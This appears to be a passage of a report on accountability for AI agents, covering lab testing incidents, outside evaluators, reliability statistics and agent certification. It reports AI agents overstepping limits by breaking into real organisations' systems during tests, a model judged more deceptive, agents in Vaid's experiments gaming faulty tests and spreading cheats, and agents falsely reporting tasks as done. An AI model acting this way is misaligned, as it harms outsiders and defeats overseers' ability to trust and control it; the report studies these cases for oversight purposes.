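| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face learned who was responsible roughly ten days after the intrusion. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by itself.

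No agent builder or deployer was involved, so every test for dividing responsibility points to the developer. OpenAI controlled the models, their safeguards and their isolation from the internet. It also had the necessary knowledge, but that knowledge was split between teams, so the many-hands problem can evidently occur inside one company. One team had begun to notice in May how much the agents were communicating, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the extent of it.

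OpenAI could also have used software it already had, which monitors a model's chain of thought and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, but it did not run this software on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It made this estimate in hindsight, after improving the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

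OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test systems and now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The company also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it.

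OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, had run the tests. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions to the model described a simulation without internet access.

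Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Its staff found it in August in another set of runs with internet access, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected.

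The same kind of harm occurred in a government test in which AISI had deliberately given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

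Responsibility is less clear in these cases than at OpenAI, because the developer supplied the model and someone else ran the test. A developer and its testing partner need to agree in advance on who checks the internet connection, who watches the runs and who can stop them. After the first incidents, Anthropic changed its containment, its monitoring and its practices for outside evaluators, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

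Some of the incidents occurred outside tests of hacking ability. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or access check, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It considers the real-world impact minimal.

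People affected by an agent's actions may judge them differently from the developer. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* covered the case in October 2026.

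The incidents show that the developer faces a conflict between testing an agent realistically and protecting outsiders. A test may understate what an agent can do if the agent has no tools or internet access, or if all the safeguards are switched on. But a more realistic test can do more harm to outsiders, who have not agreed to take part. The developer therefore has to start assessing risks before the first test with tools, and the assessment needs to cover the test itself.

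### Holding a model back

As part of its response to the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks in August on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. The slowdown was also a response to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyber attacks in the company's Preparedness Framework.

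Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, objects that the framework contained no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but had to work them out while Astra was already in development. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

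This is good evidence that a developer's assessment can stop a release, even at a large commercial cost. The reported faults also matter for ordinary agents. A refund agent that goes beyond its authorised task could do damage at any retailer, and the developer cannot rely on every retailer to set a sensible payment limit.

OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A developer with lower standards, or in greater need of revenue, could have released a similar model. The board committee provides a further check, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain doubts that a committee of part-time members without dedicated staff can oversee such decisions, though it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

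The group also criticises OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy published in May 2026 to comply with the Code and with Californian law. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to working with outside testers. The newer policy mostly covers released models and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. This difference matters because California can penalise OpenAI for breaching the newer, weaker policy. The newer policy does cover some internal models that might evade human oversight, so it might have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

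### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside assessors the kind of access that employees have. Until recently, assessors often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Testing only the final model also leaves out the company's own procedures, for example whether it monitors every use of a model.

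Assessors also needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything based on their work, according to contract excerpts that the company released in November 2025.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information would help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

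In November, METR published the first result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they know this because METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

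OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and the assessors published some themselves. The table compares the agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say so |
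| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of one model during training, with test and monitoring records | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests missed | Independent publication under OpenAI's general terms |
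| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Some public findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

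The agreements at OpenAI are narrower than the one at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Still, six weeks with internal test records is considerably more than assessors used to get, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in 2027.

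The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction, because an internal model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Transluce will send OpenAI's board committee an unredacted report that includes those results, but the other companies whose systems such a model might reach won't see them.

An unusual condition bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This reduces the risk of reporting a careless remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over awkward information that isn't recorded anywhere. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

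The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let it ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before anyone reads about them. A delay makes sense for a weakness that attackers could use. But if the model is already on sale, builders and deployers keep using it without knowing about the fault, so the delay should be short and have a fixed end.

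Money can also affect independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's role as more like contract work, since its findings mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. This work may make the models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as a check on the company.

An assessor can be useful even without the power to stop a release. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. It said publicly that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and that it expected Anthropic to revise the published version. Such criticism works only if the company cares about its reputation or someone with authority acts on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation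 programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

### What the developer cannot know

Outside assessors can tell the public more about a model and its developer, but they do not see the agents that other companies will build with the model. A model can behave very differently depending on the instructions and software it runs with. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. OpenAI reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

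This is reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, but a software company that buys access to the model and writes its own instructions and software may end up with an agent that lacks much of that protection. A test result applies to a model in a particular set-up, and a developer that sells to thousands of builders can test only a few of the set-ups they will create.

For the refund agent, the developer can simulate a shop and measure how often the model gives in to dishonest customers. The developer cannot test the retailer's payment system, refund policy or customer database, and the builder and the retailer may not yet have chosen the agent's tools and permissions.

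The Code requires tests that match a model's expected use, but for a general-purpose model the developer must partly guess what that use will be. The developer can help builders by telling them what it tested, including which tools, permissions and safeguards were switched on. If the developer had not tested the model with a payment tool, for example, a builder could focus its own tests there before the retailer tries the agent in its own setting.

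## Testing the finished agent before it is put to work

The agent builder and the deployer are responsible for testing the agent with the retailer's own systems and rules. IMDA's voluntary framework contains detailed advice on how to do this. Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. At the launch, IMDA was also preparing separate guidelines for testing agents, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026).

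### What the builder and the deployer test

IMDA addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they built or bought them, but does not specify how to divide the tests between the deploying organisation and a supplier. The table divides IMDA's four main tests between the companies in the refund case, according to what each company controls and knows.

| What to test | The builder's part | The retailer's part |
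|---|---|---|
| Task execution: whether the agent completes the job correctly | Invented claims with known answers | Past claims, compared with the clerks' decisions |
| Policy compliance: whether it follows the rules and asks for approval when required | Claims that the written policy does not cover | Claims that depend on the retailer's own exceptions |
| Tool calls: whether it uses the right tools, permissions and inputs in the right order | Whether it looks up the order before paying | Whether its login opens records it does not need |
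| Robustness: how it handles errors and unusual cases | Late or failed payment confirmations | The real payment system on a busy day |

An agent can issue a correct refund but open another customer's records along the way, or skip a fraud check that happened not to matter. IMDA and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommend testing the whole workflow, including each tool call. Ordinary software can check structured steps, such as the amount of a payment, but a person or another AI model has to judge the conversation, which is slower and introduces its own errors.

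Google and three Singapore government bodies found step-by-step records useful when they tested agents that operate a computer through the screen. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, included personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases. Its written reasoning indicated that it had sometimes treated those details as relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. The testers could then suggest more specific instructions. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does, so these records can suggest why an agent made a mistake but can't prove it.

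City Developments, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its internal agent would reveal data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages. For example, they used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. IMDA's summary describes the method but not the results. A retailer could use the same method to check for leaked addresses, by logging in as one customer and asking about another's order.

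As with the developer's tests, realistic tests can do real damage. The retailer can reduce this risk by using a copy of its database and a payment system that moves no money. Finding faults such as the double refund still requires a small joint trial on the real system.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe its failures are). It concludes that better capability does not automatically improve reliability, so even a more capable model needs a separate test for each property.

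### The number of trials

Suppose the builder tests 300 refund requests and the agent handles them all correctly. If p is the chance of failure on each request, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials the limit is about 1%, because an agent that fails on 1% of requests would still have roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300. The real failure rate could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 500 bad decisions a year.

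| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Bad decisions in 50,000 refunds | Days of the retailer's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 | Less than 1 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 22 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 219 |

Showing that the agent fails on no more than 1 request in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. A person who spends five minutes judging each of 30,000 trials needs 2,500 hours. At €30 an hour, this costs €75,000, which is more than the builder's annual fee of €60,000.

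An AI model can judge the trials much more cheaply, but its mistakes weaken the result. If it detects only 80% of failures, the agent's true failure rate after 300 apparently clean trials could still be 1.25%, or 625 bad decisions a year.

Detecting a difference in error rates between two kinds of claim can take more trials than finding a common fault. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 5% of claims in fluent English and 8% of claims in poor English. A tester who compares separate groups needs about 1,060 claims of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Submitting each claim in both fluent and poor English can reduce that number.

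Trials are almost useless for ruling out rare disasters. In the retailer example, a 3% annual chance of a mistaken €1 million payment is about one such error in 1.6 million requests. Ruling out a higher rate would take nearly five million trials without this error, or 98 years of the retailer's requests. A payment limit in the software costs €1,000, and testers can check whether it works by trying to exceed it a few times. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. This is a good reason to limit the worst actions in software and use trials for the frequent, smaller mistakes.

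### Trials that are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that one trial's result does not affect or predict another's, and that the test requests resemble the real ones. Both assumptions can fail. Suppose the builder writes ten claims and runs each 30 times. If the agent always gets a given claim right or always gets it wrong, the 300 runs amount to only ten trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%.

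Real models behave partly like this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions were in groups of four similar versions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Its average chance of getting all four versions right four times each was 92.4%. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 were 93.4% and 73.7%.

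If each of Astra's attempts had the same independent 2.2% risk of failure, its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row would have been 70%. The measured figure is higher because failures were concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Repeating a request is therefore a good way to measure how consistently the agent handles it, but a poor way to find requests the agent cannot handle.

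Similar questions are a smaller problem than identical ones. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within groups of similar questions for the 12 best models. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation. If 300 refund trials consist of 75 groups of four similar claims, they are equivalent to about 190 to 240 independent trials at these correlations. The limit then rises from 1% to between 1.3% and 1.6%.

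Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. This matters if the builder uses a second model to check the refund agent. If the agent makes a bad decision on 2% of requests and the checker misses 2% of bad decisions, about 20 a year get through when the two fail independently. The number could approach 1,000 if they tend to fail on the same requests.

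Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture. The models answered one question at a time without tools. Their failure rates therefore do not apply to a refund agent, though the clustering may well apply. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The retailer should compare the agent with its clerks, who also make mistakes.

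Dishonest customers also break the assumptions, because they choose requests to deceive the agent. A customer who finds a false story that works can reuse it and publish it online, so a 1% failure rate on ordinary requests does not limit the losses. The builder needs testers who look for such stories, and the retailer needs to notice when many customers start telling the same one.

### Agents that work together

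IMDA recommends testing agents both separately and together, because agents that each pass their own test may still conflict. In its example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent protects revenue by blocking refunds above a certain amount.

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the plan for each experiment in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

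When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's work. When the record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then received the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict on the earlier cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

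Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where the record contained an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, 84 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.5%. Vaid adds that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

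All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results cannot predict how often refund agents would copy one another's mistakes. They do show that testing one agent by itself can miss most of the problem. A retailer whose agents consult a shared history of approved refunds could add a few wrongly approved ones to a test copy and see whether the error spreads. It could also start each agent afresh. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had met an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% without that experience. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

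### From the test to a real workplace

A good test result can depend on where the agent is tested. The first version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent lost money and repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Anthropic then introduced better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The agent improved in Anthropic's own office but then lost money at the Wall Street Journal. Two offices are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the added AI supervision had seemed adequate before the agent served different customers.

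In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents under looser conditions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, chat channels, stored files and control of their own virtual computers, and some tried to break them. The eleven main case studies include agents obeying people who had no authority over them and disclosing sensitive information. Shapira and colleagues also describe attempts that the agents resisted.

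In several cases the agents reported that they had finished a task when the computer's records showed they had not. A tester should therefore check the payment system for the refund rather than rely on the agent's message that it has paid. The study shows what can go wrong but not how often it will, because the researchers were looking for failures and the agents had much wider permissions than a refund agent needs.

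IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, which can mean starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. It first gave them only to its own employees, blocked connections to outside tools, and kept them away from critical systems. It then began extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow, and used lessons from the first stage to fix network problems and reduce the number of approvals people had to give.

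The retailer could start by having the agent prepare refunds for a clerk to approve. Checking the first 3,000 requests would take 22 days and about 250 hours of clerks' time. If the clerks found no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.1%. These requests are better evidence than 3,000 invented ones because the customers, the policy and the payment system are real.

The clerks must actually check, though. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's decisions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and very fast approvals may mean reviewers have stopped checking. The retailer could also insert some deliberately wrong decisions and count how many the clerks catch.

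### What agent builders disclose

The retailer could skip some of this work if it knew what the builder had already tested. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents in their index and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The gaps were largest for business agents like the one in the refund case, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

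Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the model. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three agents, but published capability results for nine.

Builders of business agents mostly present safety as compliance with data security standards. HubSpot, for example, reported that a security firm had tried to break into its product, but did not publish the method or results. Such work can reassure a retailer about its customer data, but it does not show whether the agent invents refund rules or pays twice. An outside certificate may not show this either.

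The index covers agents available at the end of 2025, and some builders may have published more since. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantial comments. A builder with an empty entry may still have run tests, but a customer would have to ask about them.

The retailer should ask for more than a pass rate. Results can vary with the choice of tasks, the judge and the test set-up, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out. A useful answer would include:

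- the number of trials, and how many were repeats
- the version of the model and the tools and safeguards that were switched on
- who or what judged the results
- the failures that the builder found and did not fix

If the supplier will not answer, IMDA advises looking for an alternative or limiting what the agent does, for example by denying it access to sensitive data. The retailer can also make the purchase conditional on the agent passing the retailer's own acceptance test.

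### Who approves the launch

IMDA illustrates how an organisation deploying agents might divide the work among its staff. Senior leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for, which data they can reach and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design the agent, test it before launch and monitor it afterwards. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults.

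Under this division the product team tests its own work, much as the model developer does. The cybersecurity team provides a partial check, mainly on security. PwC's Singapore office has a clearer arrangement for an agent that drafts sections of reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the agent's purpose is appropriate and remains accountable for how people use it. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the agent, and the staff who use the drafts must check them.

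IMDA does not specify who should decide whether to accept the residual risk. For the refund agent, the head of customer service or finance seems a better choice than the product team, which will probably want to launch its project. Whoever signs needs the authority to refuse and a description of the risk that a non-specialist can judge. For example, the signer could be told that, after 3,000 supervised requests without a mistake and with payments limited to €200, mistaken payments should cost no more than about €10,000 a year (50 mistakes of up to €200 each). This estimate holds only while the requests resemble those in the trial.

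A retailer can reasonably accept the risk of losing its own money, but it is less clear that it can accept risks on behalf of other people. Customers who are wrongly refused need an easy way to reach a clerk, and IMDA recommends giving users a human contact for decisions they dispute. But the person whose address the agent might reveal will probably never learn that there is anyone to contact, so the retailer should remove the agent's access to that data instead of accepting the risk.

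A company can decide separately for each type of request whether to let the agent handle it. Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A retailer could let its agent pay small refunds and leave large or disputed ones to clerks.

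### A proposed readiness condition

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding standard for launching an agent. Provenance here means a record that lets people trace how each component, and the company behind it, contributed to an outcome. The table applies the paper's five requirements to the refund agent.

| Requirement | For the refund agent | Whether the companies could meet it |
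|---|---|---|
| Document how the components depend on one another, at every level | A map of the model, instructions, tools and databases | Mostly, though the builder cannot see inside the model |
| Test every combination of components that might operate together | Every set of tools that the agent might use for one request | Only if the agent has few tools |
| Have each company document its duties and when it will intervene, with weights for different kinds of responsibility | Who reports a model change and who can stop payments | Duties, yes; agreed weights are doubtful |
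| Practise the response to an incident with real people | A drill in which staff switch off the agent and recover wrong payments | Yes, at low cost |
| Check with users that consent works | Customers understand that an agent will decide their claim | Yes, but this leaves out people who are not users |

The requirement to test combinations of tools quickly becomes impractical as tools are added. An agent with four tools has 15 combinations, which need 4,500 trials at 300 each. An agent with ten tools has 1,023 combinations, which need 306,900 trials. Testing only pairs of those ten tools would take 13,500 trials but miss faults that involve three tools. Hu and colleagues exclude combinations that can never occur, so a builder could also reduce the work by preventing certain tools from operating together. The requirement is therefore most useful as a reason to keep an agent's action space small.

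The five requirements do not set a maximum failure rate or require anyone to accept the residual risk. A refund agent could meet all five and still make 500 bad decisions a year. The requirements would work better alongside a numerical limit on failures and a named person who approves the launch.

Hu and colleagues tested part of their proposal by attaching monitoring software to agents on four sets of benchmark tasks. The monitors predicted failure from the early steps of a task considerably better than chance. In one set of web tasks, agents that returned to the home page early had an estimated 86% risk of failing. A monitor like this could stop a refund agent before it pays.

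Predicting a failure does not establish who caused it. Hu and colleagues blame a badly chosen search on the tool's developer, and a detour to an outside search engine on the platform's operator. These interpretations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

The proposal could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the extra records and tests. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust is holding back the use of agents, so wider use will repay the expense. That may be true for the industry, but it does not help a builder with a €60,000 contract pay for 300,000 trials. Almost anyone can afford the component map and the incident drill, and they seem worth adopting first.

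### Changes that require new tests

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a new review of the agent, such as changes to the model or tools, changes in the business, worsening performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for minor changes, such as small edits to the instructions. A new model or more autonomy may need a full review, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

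A small edit to an agent's instructions can have a large effect on its behavior. Vaid traced much of the cheating in his teams of agents to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated before they had any record of other agents' work, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without it.

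The builder can check for new faults by automatically running a standard set of 300 varied requests after every change to the agent. The set is almost certain to catch a new fault that affects 5% of requests, but it has a 74% chance of missing one that affects 1 in 1,000. The builder should also replace some of the requests regularly, or it may end up adjusting the agent to pass the test.

A new model is the hardest change for the retailer to deal with, because trials of the old model are weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The retailer may not know that the model has changed. HubSpot's platform, for example, selects the model automatically. The retailer therefore needs the builder to announce model changes early enough for new tests, and the builder needs the same notice from the model developer.

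## Certification and insurance of agents

A retailer that can't repeat all of a builder's tests can ask for a certificate instead. Certification means an outside body examined an agent, or the organisation behind it, and found that it met a published standard at the time. A certificate gives the retailer evidence and may save it some checking, but doesn't change its duties.

Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, asked for comments on the use of AI in finance. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026, explains that the firm using an agent remains accountable even after certification or an outside review. In AIUC's example, an assessor can test whether an agent might make an unauthorised refund,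 but the firm still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Some certificates also help companies get insurance. AIUC planned to insure the companies that sell AI, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The retailer would benefit only indirectly, because it would first need a valid claim against the agent builder, which the insurer would then help the builder pay.

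### Certifying a company's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to govern its AI. A builder certified to this standard should have a procedure for finding faults such as the double refund, but its agent may still issue a refund twice.

UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, examines a customer's AI management system but does not certify any AI product or its output, according to its *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026). The customer keeps "sole responsibility" for designing, testing and operating its AI. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a check at least once a year.

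UL Solutions also limits its liability to the fees and expenses that the customer has paid. If a builder paid €30,000 for its certificate, UL Solutions would owe at most €30,000 under these terms, even if careless certification contributed to a €1 million loss. The certifier therefore has much less at stake than the companies relying on its work, although a bad certificate could damage its reputation.

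A separate standard applies to the certifiers themselves. It sets requirements for their competence and impartiality, as iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes.

UL Solutions also certifies AI products. Under its *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), the certificate is valid for three years, and UL Solutions may write its own criteria if none exist for a product. Three years is a long time for an agent, since its builder may change the model several times in that time.

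### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, applies to a specific agent and the system around it. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can track what goes wrong and often require companies to take certain steps to get certified.

Certification involves six steps:

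1. The builder decides which agent to put forward. Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the builder's safeguards, and the builder fixes them.
3. An accredited auditor checks the builder's policies and technical evidence, including production code, settings and logs.
4. AIUC tests the agent itself, for example by trying to manipulate it into ignoring its instructions or misusing its tools.
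5. The auditor writes a report. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. The certificate expires after 12 months.

Fin, which sells a customer service agent, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process takes roughly four to ten weeks. Other firms offering the audit include Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, and the British standards body BSI, which describes its role in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

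The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The table compares them with the refund agent's five faults.

| Fault | What AIUC-1 requires | What might still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customers talk the agent into refunds | Outside testers try to manipulate the agent and trigger unauthorised actions | The testers do not know the false stories that this retailer's customers tell |
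| The agent invents a refund rule | Safeguards and outside tests for made-up answers | Only the retailer can recognise some false rules |
| The agent pays twice | Checks on tool use and caps on transactions | Each payment looks authorised by itself |
| The agent refuses more claims in poor English | Safeguards and outside tests for biased output | Monitoring for discriminatory patterns is optional |
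| The agent reveals a private address | Limits on data access and safeguards against leaks | The retailer grants wider access later |

AIUC-1 seems strongest on manipulation, made-up answers and data leaks. It is weaker on faults that depend on one retailer's systems or show up only across many decisions. A builder can expand the outside tests to cover risks that matter to its customers, so the retailer could ask the builder to include delayed payments and paired claims in good and poor English.

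Some useful safeguards are optional, including human approval for sensitive actions, a way for users to stop the agent, and a document dividing responsibilities between the builder's platform and the deployer. A retailer should therefore ask which optional safeguards the builder chose.

AIUC-1 also requires builders to check the companies that supply their models. Its suggested criteria include data handling, security and legal compliance, but not the developer's test results on whether the model deceives or keeps to authorised tasks. A certified builder could therefore know little about the model's behaviour beyond what tests of its own agent show.

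### The tests and the insured companies

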